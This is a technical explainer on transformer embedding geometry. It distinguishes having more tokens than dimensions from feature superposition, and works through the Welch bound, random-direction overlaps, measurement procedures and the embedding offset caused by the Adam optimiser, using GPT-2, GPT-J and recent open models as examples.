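# More tokens than dimensions versus feature superposition in transformer embeddings

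## The two claims and the terms they use

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The number of different tokens, V, is usually in the tens of thousands or more. The number of entries in each vector, d, is the model's width and is much smaller, usually between several hundred and several thousand. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

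Researchers who study the internals of transformers sometimes use "superposition" to describe a model having more tokens than embedding dimensions. The same word also names a much stronger hypothesis, that a network stores more properties of text than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The two ideas share some geometry and are easy to describe in each other's terms. Following a single token through a model introduces most of the terms needed to distinguish them.

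### One token's path through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, it has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens, a width of d = 768 and 12 layers.

Outside the network, a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Spaces count as part of a token, so " Hello" with a leading space is number 18435 and "Hello" without one is number 15496. These are two different inputs to the model, and any similarity between them has to come from training.

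The embedding matrix is a table with one row for each token and one column for each dimension, here 50,257 by 768, or about 38.6 million numbers. To get the token vector of " Hello", the model looks up the 768 entries in row 18435. Mathematically, this is the same as multiplying a list of 50,257 entries, all zero except for a 1 at position 18435, by the embedding matrix. Each token has its own list, and the lists are all perpendicular to each other because no two have their 1 in the same place. The rows of the matrix have only 768 entries, about one for every 65 tokens, so they cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

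GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the 768-dimensional vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own stream. At first, the stream at " Hello" encodes little more than the identity of that token. Over the 12 layers, it picks up information from earlier tokens until it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

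At the far end stands the unembedding matrix, also called the language-model head, which again has V rows and d columns. The model normalises the final vector, h, and multiplies it entry by entry with each row, summing the products. This dot product gives one score per token: s_i = u_i · h, where u_i is the row of token i. A function by the name of softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities:

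p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

GPT-2 uses a single table for input and output, so the row that represents " Hello" as an input token also scores " Hello" as a possible next token. This is called weight tying, and its appeal is mostly that it saves parameters. In Pythia 70M, a very small research model with separate input and output tables, the two tables make up over 73 percent of all parameters, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. At 2.8 billion parameters the share falls to about 9 percent, and many larger models use separate tables.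 The Qwen3 family ties them in its models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 also have separate tables, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that share one.

"The embeddings" can mean different things in different models. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with a tied table shared between input and output and one with separate tables, after aligning the tables with a linear map. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the tied table scored 0.719 against the other run's output table and 0.525 against its input table. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying may not account for all of the gap, but the same ordering appeared when they compared GPT-Neo with Pythia. A tied table like GPT-2's is mostly an output table that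 also serves as the input, so measurements made on it may not carry over to a model with a separate input table. Claims that embeddings are in superposition should therefore specify which matrix is meant.

### Directions, overlaps and features

A vector's direction is where it points, regardless of its length. One mile north and five miles north are different vectors with the same direction.

The overlap of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Most of the literature calls it "cosine similarity". North and east have an overlap of 0, north and north-east about 0.71, and north and south −1. Vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular in practice, so people work with a tolerance. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) counts two vectors as almost orthogonal when their overlap lies between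 −ε and ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle can be anywhere from about 84 to 96 degrees.

Features are harder to define. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, or of part of it, and calls the idea fuzzy. His examples include "this text is Python code", "this text is a Bible verse" and "this token is the last one in the phrase Eiffel Tower". He adds that the term normally covers only properties that the model represents and that recur across inputs, such as "is this a dog" rather than "is this one particular photograph". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the superposition hypothesis its current form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them. Researchers disagree about whether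 a token's identity ("this token is *the*") counts as a feature, and the answer matters a lot for comparing the two claims.

Researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions. Earlier work on word vectors found a direction that separates male from female words and another that separates singular from plural. If "plural" has a direction, a later layer can detect it by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that direction, and a large result means the property is present.

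A feature is sparse if most inputs lack it. For example, most text is not a Bible verse, and most tokens do not end the phrase "Eiffel Tower". A description can also be sparse, meaning that it uses only a few of the available terms. A library's catalogue may have thousands of subject headings, but the entry for any one book uses three or four of them.

Sparsity matters because directions that are not quite perpendicular cause errors. Suppose the directions for "plural" and "written in French" have an overlap of 0.1. For a plural English noun, the reading for French is then slightly too high. This error is called interference. It does the most harm when both features are present, because each distorts the reading of the other. Sparse features rarely occur together. If each occurs in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both occur together in 0.01 percent.

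### The two claims

The terms above are enough to state both claims, in one sentence each.

- Vocabulary overcompleteness: the model has more token vectors than dimensions (V exceeds d), so the token vectors are linearly dependent and cannot all be perpendicular.
- Feature superposition: the network represents more sparse features than it has dimensions (m exceeds d, where m is the number of features), along nearly perpendicular directions from which they can be read back.

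A set of vectors is "linearly dependent" if at least one of them is a weighted sum of others. On a flat map, for example, any arrow is a weighted sum of an arrow pointing north and an arrow pointing east, so adding a third arrow to those two makes the set linearly dependent.

You can check the first claim for GPT-2 small by comparing the vocabulary size and the embedding dimension in its configuration file. The claim was already true before training, when the embedding matrix held only random numbers. The second claim is about what training put into the vectors, and the configuration file does not contain m. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the second claim, in which the internal vector is a sum of many more than d sparse features along nearly perpendicular vectors, but the plain statement is enough to see how people infer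 one claim from the other.

### The step from one to the other

Nanda's glossary defines superposition as a model representing more than n features in an n-dimensional space. He then considers a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, roughly the figures for GPT-2 small, and infers that "there almost has to be more features than dimensions, and thus superposition".

The conclusion follows from the two figures only if 50,000 tokens involve more than 768 features, a premise the passage leaves unstated. There are at least two ways to supply it. One could count every token's identity as a feature, in which case m is at least 50,000 and the conclusion follows from the definition. Nanda may well have this in mind, since elsewhere in the glossary he gives "is the current token *the*" as an example of a feature. Or one could make the weaker assumption that a model needs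 more than 768 general properties to tell so many tokens apart and use them well. That is plausible, but it is an estimate about language and the model, and the difference between 50,000 and 768 does not establish it. The "almost" in Nanda's sentence would suit the second reading better.

Nanda calls the result "not very surprising" and distinguishes it from another kind of superposition that he finds harder to understand. He calls the unsurprising kind bottleneck superposition. A bottleneck is a space with a map coming in from a larger space and a map going out to a larger space, and the residual stream is the main example. In his account, a bottleneck mostly stores features until a later layer reads them, and the only interference to worry about comes from features overlapping when they are read.

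The other kind is neuron superposition, in which a network computes on more features than it has neurons. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that applies a non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. In neuron superposition, a single neuron may respond to several features, and a change in one feature disturbs the others in ways that are hard to trace. Nanda leaves open whether this is really harder for a model to handle. The argument from 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions concerns storage in the residual stream, and he does not extend it to neurons.

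The broad definition also appears outside his glossary. Elhage and colleagues explain the hypothesis in terms of neurons, but they note that superposition can also occur in a word embedding, since "superposition simply means that there are more features than dimensions". By that wording, comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is enough to decide whether an embedding has superposition, provided that the things counted are features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first came out in 2024, traces the modern notion of superposition to earlier work on embeddings.

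In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) takes a similar step from the same mismatch between V and d, but also computes the overlap between token vectors in dozens of open models. When the overlaps cluster tightly around zero, Guha considers this consistent with active use of superposition, and describes the tokens as being in superposition alongside the model's learned features. When the average overlap is well above zero, Guha concludes that the model does not appear to use superposition "at the embedding level".

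The models in that second group also have far more tokens than dimensions, so an argument from the count alone would imply that they are in superposition too. Guha tests whether the token vectors are nearly perpendicular. This differs from Nanda's test, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Guha also acknowledges that extending the result from token vectors to feature directions remains a hypothesis.

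Other writers are more cautious. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes the embedding as a compression from about 50,000 dimensions to 768 and adds only that superposition may also play a part. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) leaves open whether token embeddings exhibit superposition at all.

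### Two uses of "overcomplete"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "overcomplete", which roughly means having more vectors than the space needs. Both claims fit this definition, but they are about different vectors.

The term "overcomplete" came into this field from sparse coding, a method that describes each data item as a combination of a few elements, called atoms, from a fixed list called a dictionary. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) applied the method to natural images, as a model of how cells in the visual cortex respond to them. They call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, or m > d in the notation used for transformers. The atoms are then not independent, so the same image can be described in many ways, and sparse coding selects a description that uses only the atoms it needs.

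The number of images does not determine whether their code is overcomplete. Ten thousand photographs of 144 pixels each give far more vectors than dimensions, but this does not imply an overcomplete code. The photographs are the data, and the number of atoms needed to describe them well has to be found separately.

In the argument from vocabulary size, the V token vectors correspond to the photographs, because they are the vectors to be explained. Calling them overcomplete is correct in linear algebra, since they outnumber the dimensions they occupy. But a reader who takes the word in its sparse-coding sense mistakes "V exceeds d" for "m exceeds d".

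Suppose a paint catalogue lists 1,000 paints and records each as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. Then V is 1,000 and d is 3, so the paints' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Three atoms, one for each primary, describe every paint exactly, so m equals d. But if nearly all the paints turned out to be close to a mixture of one or two of eleven basic colours, a dictionary of eleven atoms would give short descriptions of them, and m would be 11 in a space of 3 dimensions. V and d are the same in both cases, so finding that m is 11 would be a discovery about the paints.

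The two uses coincide if every token vector is its own atom. The dictionary is then the embedding matrix, m equals V, and each token is described by a single atom, its own vector. This is the first of the two readings of Nanda's inference, stated in terms of dictionaries. Critics would say that such a dictionary explains nothing because it repeats the data. Defenders can reply that the model has to keep every token distinct and that it scores each one separately at the output.

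Distinguishing V, d and m lets a reader judge which of the two claims "the embeddings are in superposition" expresses, and whether the evidence for it includes more than the size of the vocabulary.

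## Working out what the vocabulary size alone forces

GPT-2 small's embedding table has 50,257 token vectors in only 768 dimensions, so some of the vectors must overlap, as they would in any table of that size, trained or random. Overlap is evidence of something learned only if it differs from what the table's size alone would produce.

### Rank and linear dependence

A set of vectors is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it has, which always equals the largest number of linearly independent columns. The embedding matrix has d columns, so its rank is at most d, however many rows it has. GPT-2 small has 50,257 token vectors with 768 dimensions each, so at most 768 of them can be linearly independent. If 768 are, as in almost any table of random numbers that size, then each of the other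 49,489 is a weighted sum of those 768.

Perpendicular vectors are always independent. To see why, suppose that some weighted sum of perpendicular, non-zero vectors comes to zero:

c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + ... + c_n x_n = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with x_1 removes every term but the first, leaving c_1 times the squared length of x_1 equal to zero. Since x_1 has nonzero length, c_1 must be zero. The same argument shows that the other weights are zero, so none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others. At most d vectors in d dimensions can therefore be mutually perpendicular, so V token vectors cannot all be perpendicular when V exceeds d.

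Linear dependence alone does little harm. North, east and north-east are linearly dependent on a flat map but still easy to tell apart. Linear dependence also gives no useful description of a token, because the weighted sum for each token will usually involve all 768 of the chosen vectors, whereas a sparse dictionary would use only a few atoms.

### The Welch bound

The rank argument shows that some overlap is unavoidable, but not how much. The engineer L. R. Welch answered that in 1974, while working on signals that share a communications channel and should disturb one another as little as possible. For V vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

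sqrt( (V − d) / (d (V − 1)) )

At least one pair of vectors must overlap by at least this much, ignoring sign. The same number is a lower limit on the root-mean-square overlap, which is the square root of the average squared overlap across all pairs. *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) describes this second limit as a very powerful application of Welch's result. For a vocabulary, the second limit is more informative because it concerns all pairs of tokens, not only the pair with the largest overlap.

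Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, prove the mean-square version from the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. Scale every token vector to length 1, which leaves the overlaps unchanged, and write the overlap of token i with token j in row i and column j of a V-by-V matrix G. Its diagonal is all 1s, since every vector has an overlap of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues of G are the factors by which it stretches space along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The proof uses standard facts about them:

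1. G is the product of a V-by-d matrix and its transpose, so its rank is at most d. At most d of its eigenvalues are non-zero, and none is negative.
2. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is V.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all entries in G.

When d numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. Here each would be V/d, and their squares would add up to V²/d. The squared entries of G therefore add up to at least V²/d. The diagonal accounts for V of this, which leaves at least V(V − d)/d for the other V(V − 1) entries. The mean-square overlap is therefore at least (V − d)/(d(V − 1)), and the square root of that is the Welch bound. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square, so the bound applies to it too.

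For three vectors in a plane, the bound is sqrt(1/4), or 0.5. Vectors at 120 degrees to each other meet this bound, since every pair has an overlap of −0.5. No other arrangement of three can have a smaller maximum overlap in absolute value.

The root-mean-square overlap equals the bound exactly when the d eigenvalues are equal, meaning the vectors are isotropic (spread evenly over all directions). The largest overlap also equals the bound only if every pair has an overlap of the same size. Such arrangements exist only for certain combinations of V and d. They can never have more than d(d + 1)/2 vectors, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

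The mean-square bound constrains the total squared overlap but not how it is distributed among pairs. Suppose GPT-2's tokens lay along 768 perpendicular axes, with about 65 tokens on each. About one pair in 780 would overlap completely, and the rest would be exactly perpendicular. The root-mean-square overlap would be the same as if every pair overlapped by 0.0358. The average therefore cannot distinguish a table with a little overlap everywhere from one with overlap concentrated in tight clusters.

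Welch's paper gives a family of bounds based on higher powers of the overlap. The next bound, as Datta and colleagues write it, is nontrivial only if V exceeds d(d + 1)/2. For d = 768 this threshold is 295,296, far more than GPT-2's vocabulary, so only the first bound matters here.

### What the bound comes to in real models

For GPT-2 small, the fraction under the square root is 49,489 / (768 × 50,256), or about 0.00128, so the bound is 0.0358, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

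For comparison, *VASAE* (2026) gives the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 2024 model. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives those of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from 2026, and includes reserved and padding rows in its count of output matrix rows. The table's last column shows the root-mean-square overlap of random directions, 1/sqrt(d).

| Model | V | d | Welch bound | Random directions |
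|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 0.0358 | 0.0361 |
| GPT-2's vocabulary at a larger width | 50,257 | 4,096 | 0.0150 | 0.0156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 0.0154 | 0.0156 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |

All of these are well within the tolerance of 0.1 that Luisto's survey gives as an example of "almost orthogonal". Qwen3.5-4B has 97 tokens per dimension, but its token vectors could still be within about a degree of perpendicular on average.

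Vocabulary size has almost no effect on the bound once V is much larger than d. Doubling GPT-2's vocabulary would raise the bound from 0.0358 to 0.0359, and no vocabulary could raise it above 0.0361, because the formula approaches 1/sqrt(d) as V grows. Width matters much more: going from 768 to 4,096 dimensions cuts the forced overlap by more than half.

### Why random directions come so close

If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions points along the first axis, their overlap is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The root-mean-square overlap of random directions is therefore 1/sqrt(d), regardless of how many directions there are.

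According to Liu and colleagues, the squared overlap follows a beta distribution with mean 1/d. In 768 dimensions, about 95 percent of random pairs have an overlap between −0.072 and 0.072. This clustering near zero, called concentration, occurs because a random vector has many entries of similar size and random sign, and their contributions to a dot product mostly cancel.

A root-mean-square overlap near the Welch bound does not show that training arranged the vectors well. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) make this point about sets of feature directions in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They compute the interference that remains when the best possible linear rule reads each feature, then divide it by the minimum for that number of directions and dimensions, which is the square of the Welch bound. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 trained matrices in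 their study were further from the minimum, with scores from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Most of these matrices came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a sparse dictionary for a model's internal vectors.

The largest overlap in a random table of GPT-2's size should be about 0.22, far above the average and six times the Welch bound, because some of the table's roughly 1.26 billion pairs of tokens will be unusually close. Arranging the vectors deliberately can lower it. Guha started from random vectors, used gradient descent to push the closest pairs apart, and fitted a formula to the largest overlap that remained. With GPT-2's dimensions the formula gives about 0.08, though this is an extrapolation, since at a width of 768 Guha tested no more than 8,000 vectors. Anyone who claims that token vectors are "as perpendicular as possible" should therefore say whether they mean the average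 overlap or the largest.

### Room for many directions

If exact perpendicularity is not required, the number of directions that fit is enormous. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε, in either sense, is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). With n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the tolerance is less than n² exp(−dε²/2). If this is no more than 1, some random draws must contain no such pair at all. Solving for n shows that at least

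n = exp(dε²/4)

directions fit. For d = 768 and ε = 0.24 this is about 63,500, enough for GPT-2's vocabulary. With ε = 0.3 it is about 32 million. Doubling the width squares the number, so 1,536 dimensions have room for about 4 billion directions at ε = 0.24.

Writers on superposition usually get to this point through the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984 about squeezing points into fewer dimensions. In the form that Guha uses, it guarantees that a linear map can take n unit vectors into d dimensions and change every dot product by at most ε, provided that

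d ≥ C ln(n) / ε²

where C is a constant that depends on the construction. Guha takes 8 as the best proven value. Applied to the V one-hot lists, which are all perpendicular, the lemma guarantees an embedding matrix whose rows are all nearly perpendicular. Its proof uses random maps, so a random embedding matrix will usually do.

Guha applies the formula to Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. With ε = 0.0645, the formula gives room for only about 8 directions. Guha attributes the gap between 8 and 32,000 to training, saying it packs vectors much better than chance. But the lemma's ε limits the overlap of every pair, while Guha's ε is the mean measured overlap plus two standard deviations, which some pairs exceed. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean overlap of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.0156, so their ε by Guha's measure would be about 0.031, lower than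 the trained embeddings' 0.0645. The gap is therefore not evidence that trained vectors are better packed than random ones.

A model can also have room for features it hasn't learned. A version of GPT-2 that represented exactly 500 features, each on its own perpendicular direction, would have no superposition, but its 768 dimensions would still have room for 32 million directions with overlaps below 0.3. The calculation uses only d and ε, so it gives the same result for this model, the real GPT-2 and an untrained network. Guha's *Representational Capacity* describes its capacity estimates, which reach about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, as limits on what is geometrically possible, not counts of what a model has learned.

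The lemma does show that more features than dimensions can fit in a network, at least as separate directions. This answers the objection that a network could not store that many features because they would not fit.

### Distinct tokens need not be nearly perpendicular

As shown above, V tokens can be nearly perpendicular, but they don't have to be for the model to tell them apart, even in two dimensions.

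The vectors of 50,257 tokens can be arrows from the centre of a circle of radius 1 to points spaced evenly around it, one per token. If the final vector h equals the arrow for token i, then token i has a score of 1, because the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1. Every other token's score is the cosine of a non-zero angle, which is less than 1. The right token therefore has the highest score, whichever of the 50,257 it is, even though neighbouring arrows are only 0.007 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.999999992.

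Setting the other 766 entries of each vector to zero places the same arrangement in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. V and d then match the model's, but the root-mean-square overlap is 0.71 instead of 0.036.

The construction depends on exact arithmetic. The scores of neighbouring tokens differ by about 8 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer would round both scores to 1. Making h longer does not fix this, because the spacing between representable numbers grows along with the scores. Even with exact arithmetic, h would need a length of about 128 million for softmax to make the right token only 2.7 times as probable as its neighbour, because their scores would have to differ by 1.

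Limited precision and the need for clear differences between scores are therefore good reasons for a real model to spread its tokens out, but neither follows from V being larger than d.

High overlap does not always make tokens hard to separate, either. In a model with a separate output table, adding the same vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix changes every token's score by c · h. Because all the scores shift equally, the softmax probabilities stay the same, at least in exact arithmetic. But if the original rows were random unit vectors and c had a length of 10, the typical overlap would rise from nearly 0 to about 0.99. Overlaps in trained tables vary a great deal from model to model, and the vocabulary size does not determine how large they are in a given model.

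### Why overlap costs nothing at lookup

Interference requires several things to be active at once, but at the embedding matrix only one token is active per position. The model copies that token's row without adding any part of other rows, however much they overlap with it. If all rows have length 1 and no two are the same, the row with the highest dot product with the stream identifies the token exactly, as on the circle.

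*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this changes when several features are active together. Each of the three arrows at 120 degrees stands for a feature that is either absent or present to some positive degree. If only the first is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows add up to zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from having no features at all. Only the number of active features has changed, not the overlaps between the arrows.

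GPT-2 first adds vectors immediately after lookup, when it adds the position vector to the token vector. Any overlap between the two can make either harder to read, but this isn't interference between different tokens. Contributions from different tokens are first combined in the first layer's attention step, which copies information from earlier positions into the current one. Attention passes each position's vector through further matrices before adding it, so the overlaps that matter from then on are those between the transformed vectors, which can be larger or smaller than the overlaps in the embedding matrix.

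As a simplified case, suppose a position in the residual stream held the plain sum of several token vectors, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. With ten tokens in the sum, each one's reading would be about 1, give or take 0.11. The highest reading among the roughly 50,000 absent tokens would be about 0.5, so the ten would still stand out. With fifty tokens in the sum, some absent tokens would have readings of about 1 and be indistinguishable from those present. Both cases use the same table of vectors, with a root-mean-square overlap of 0.036.

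The general results have the same form. Shi and colleagues review how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear rule to read back any combination of k active features out of m, within a set error. The required width grows nearly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of m. Methods that search for the few active features behind each vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k, given suitable directions. In both cases, the required width depends much more on k, which is 1 for tokens at lookup, than on m.

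## Measuring overlap in a trained embedding matrix

A trained embedding matrix can have far more overlap than its size makes unavoidable, or hardly any more. Measuring the overlap requires only the matrix, which anyone can download for an open model.

### The procedure

1. Choose the input table, the output table or the tied table, and delete any padding rows, which belong to no token. Record the length of each remaining row.
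2. Divide each row by its length, then compute the mean overlap and the root-mean-square overlap over all pairs of tokens.
3. Compute the Welch bound for the same V and d, and repeat step 2 on a table of random numbers with the same shape. The random table is the control.
4. Go back to the original rows, subtract their average (the centroid) from each one, and repeat step 2. The name for this is centring.
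5. Compute the singular values of the scaled rows, before and after centring. They measure how far the table extends along each of d perpendicular axes.

There is a shortcut that handles all pairs of tokens at once. Write X for the table of scaled rows and S for the sum of those rows. Then

mean overlap = (|S|² − V) / (V(V − 1))

mean-square overlap = (Q − V) / (V(V − 1))

where Q is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀX, a matrix with only d rows and d columns. Subtracting V removes each token's overlap with itself. Sampling also works. To measure the vectors inside the layers of code models, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the overlap of 10,000 random pairs. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the mean but will miss most near-duplicates.

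The Welch bound does not limit the mean overlap, because positive and negative overlaps cancel. However, the root-mean-square overlap is never smaller than the mean, so if a table's mean is far above the bound, its root-mean-square is too.

The squared singular values of the matrix of scaled rows are the d eigenvalues from the proof of the Welch bound. The square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares gives an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when the eigenvalues are all equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. For a large vocabulary, it is roughly 1 divided by the mean-square overlap, so a root-mean-square overlap of 0.1 means about 100 effective dimensions, even in a model thousands of dimensions wide.

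### GPT-J's shared offset

GPT-J is an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It has GPT-2's 50,257 tokens but a width of 4,096, which gives a Welch bound of 0.0150. *Mapping the semantic void*, a blog post exploring GPT-J's embedding space, reports three distances from which one can estimate the mean overlap:

- The token vectors are about 2 units long.
- Their centroid lies 1.718 from the origin.
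- The tokens lie about 1 from the centroid.

If the vectors pointed in random directions, they would almost cancel out, and the centroid would lie only about 0.009 from the origin.

Each token vector is the centroid plus its own remainder. The remainders sum to zero, so the average dot product between token vectors is the squared length of the centroid, 1.718² or about 2.95. Dividing by the product of two typical lengths, 2 × 2, gives a mean overlap of about 0.74, or an angle of 42 degrees. The root-mean-square overlap must be at least this large, or roughly fifty times the bound. By the measure above, the table has fewer than two effective dimensions out of 4,096.

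Nearly all of this overlap comes from the shared offset. Centring leaves remainders about 1 unit long, whose average dot product is practically zero. Because that average is near zero for any table after centring, the informative figure is the root-mean-square overlap of the remainders. The post does not give this figure, but it reports that the distances between ten million random pairs of tokens fall in a narrow band. Two remainders of length 1 with overlap c are sqrt(2 − 2c) apart, so a narrow band of distances means a narrow range of overlaps.

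Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would also be at nearly equal distances. The post's author finds this narrowness surprising and suggests that the tokens repel one another, but repulsion isn't needed to explain it. The post also describes the tokens as lying where two spherical shells intersect. A random cloud would fit that description too, because in a high-dimensional space it looks like a thin shell from any reference point, as a note added after readers' comments explains. However, a random cloud centred on the origin would not have a centroid 1.718 away from the origin.

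### How researchers explained the offset

Researchers knew about anisotropy, an uneven spread of vectors, before transformers became common. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied 300-dimensional word vectors from older methods such as word2vec and GloVe. The centroid's length was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After centring, about 10 of the 300 directions still accounted for much of the variation, and the top two tracked how common a word was. Removing the centroid and the top two or three directions brought the overlaps closer to human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, so the shared part had been obscuring information about meaning.

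Gao et al. (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, reported that training with a tied embedding matrix pushed most word vectors into a narrow cone. They thought this limited what the vectors could represent, and proposed a training penalty to reduce it. In 2021, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu found that the cone came mostly from all the vectors shifting away from the origin together, and that the vectors were spread almost evenly around their new centre.

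Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, traced the shift to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the model's parameters. At each prediction, training moves the correct token's output row towards the final vector h by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It moves every other row away from h in proportion to its token's probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second is correct, the changes are proportional to −0.67h, +0.76h and −0.09h. These add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the centroid of the rows where it is.

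Most language models instead use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's change by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their changes relative to those of common tokens. A rare token is almost never the correct answer, so most of its changes point away from h. The changes therefore no longer cancel, and the centroid drifts.

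To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in how Adam treated the embeddings. Their variant, Coupled Adam, uses one average scale for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the centroid was 0.82 of the average vector length with standard Adam and 0.03 with Coupled Adam. If the vectors have similar lengths, the mean overlap fell from about 0.67 to 0.001. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the length ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.14. V and d were the same within each pair, so neither can explain the difference.

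The small model also predicted text slightly better without the offset, and the correlation between its overlaps and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, Coupled Adam made a negligible difference to prediction with the larger dataset and made it slightly worse with a quarter of the data.

Removing the offset still left the spread uneven by one measure. In the 125-million-parameter models trained with Coupled Adam, the smallest singular value was between 1.7 and 4.8 percent of the largest, compared with about 78 percent expected for a random table of the same shape. The same models scored between 0.83 and 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of isotropy, which compares a sum over all tokens in different directions and responds mostly to the centroid. A claim that token vectors are "isotropic after centring" should therefore name the measure.

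The analysis concerns the output side, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise attributes the offset to the output rather than the input embeddings. When a model ties the two into one table, the input embeddings have the offset too. Researchers have also become less sure that uneven spread is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that syntax may favour an arrangement in few dimensions, which could help a model generalise.

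### Current models

*Kronecker Embeddings* is mainly about a replacement for the input table, but it also measures the mean overlap before centring in six recent open models. The Welch bounds below follow from the values of V and d it lists.

| Model | V | d | Welch bound | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
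| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 | 1,152 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 49,152 | 576 | 0.041 | 0.45 |

GPT-J's large offset is not typical of these models. Gemma 3 has the most tokens per dimension, about 228, yet its mean overlap is less than half that of Llama 3.2, which has 63 tokens per dimension. SmolLM2 has the smallest vocabulary and by far the largest mean overlap. The mean alone implies that the root-mean-square overlap is at least eleven times the bound for SmolLM2 and at least six times for Llama 3.2. DeepSeek-V3 has a mean of 0.01, so its root-mean-square overlap could be close to the bound or well above it.

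DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, the two models with the lowest means, have separate input and output embeddings, which is consistent with the offset coming from the output side. They are also much larger than the three tied models in the table (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2), so size could explain some of the difference.

*Kronecker Embeddings* attributes SmolLM2's high overlap to its small size and limited training. Small size fits the experiments with Adam, in which the largest models had smaller offsets. Limited training fits them less well, because the offset grew with training. In the 125-million-parameter model, the centroid's relative length rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.82 after 20 billion.

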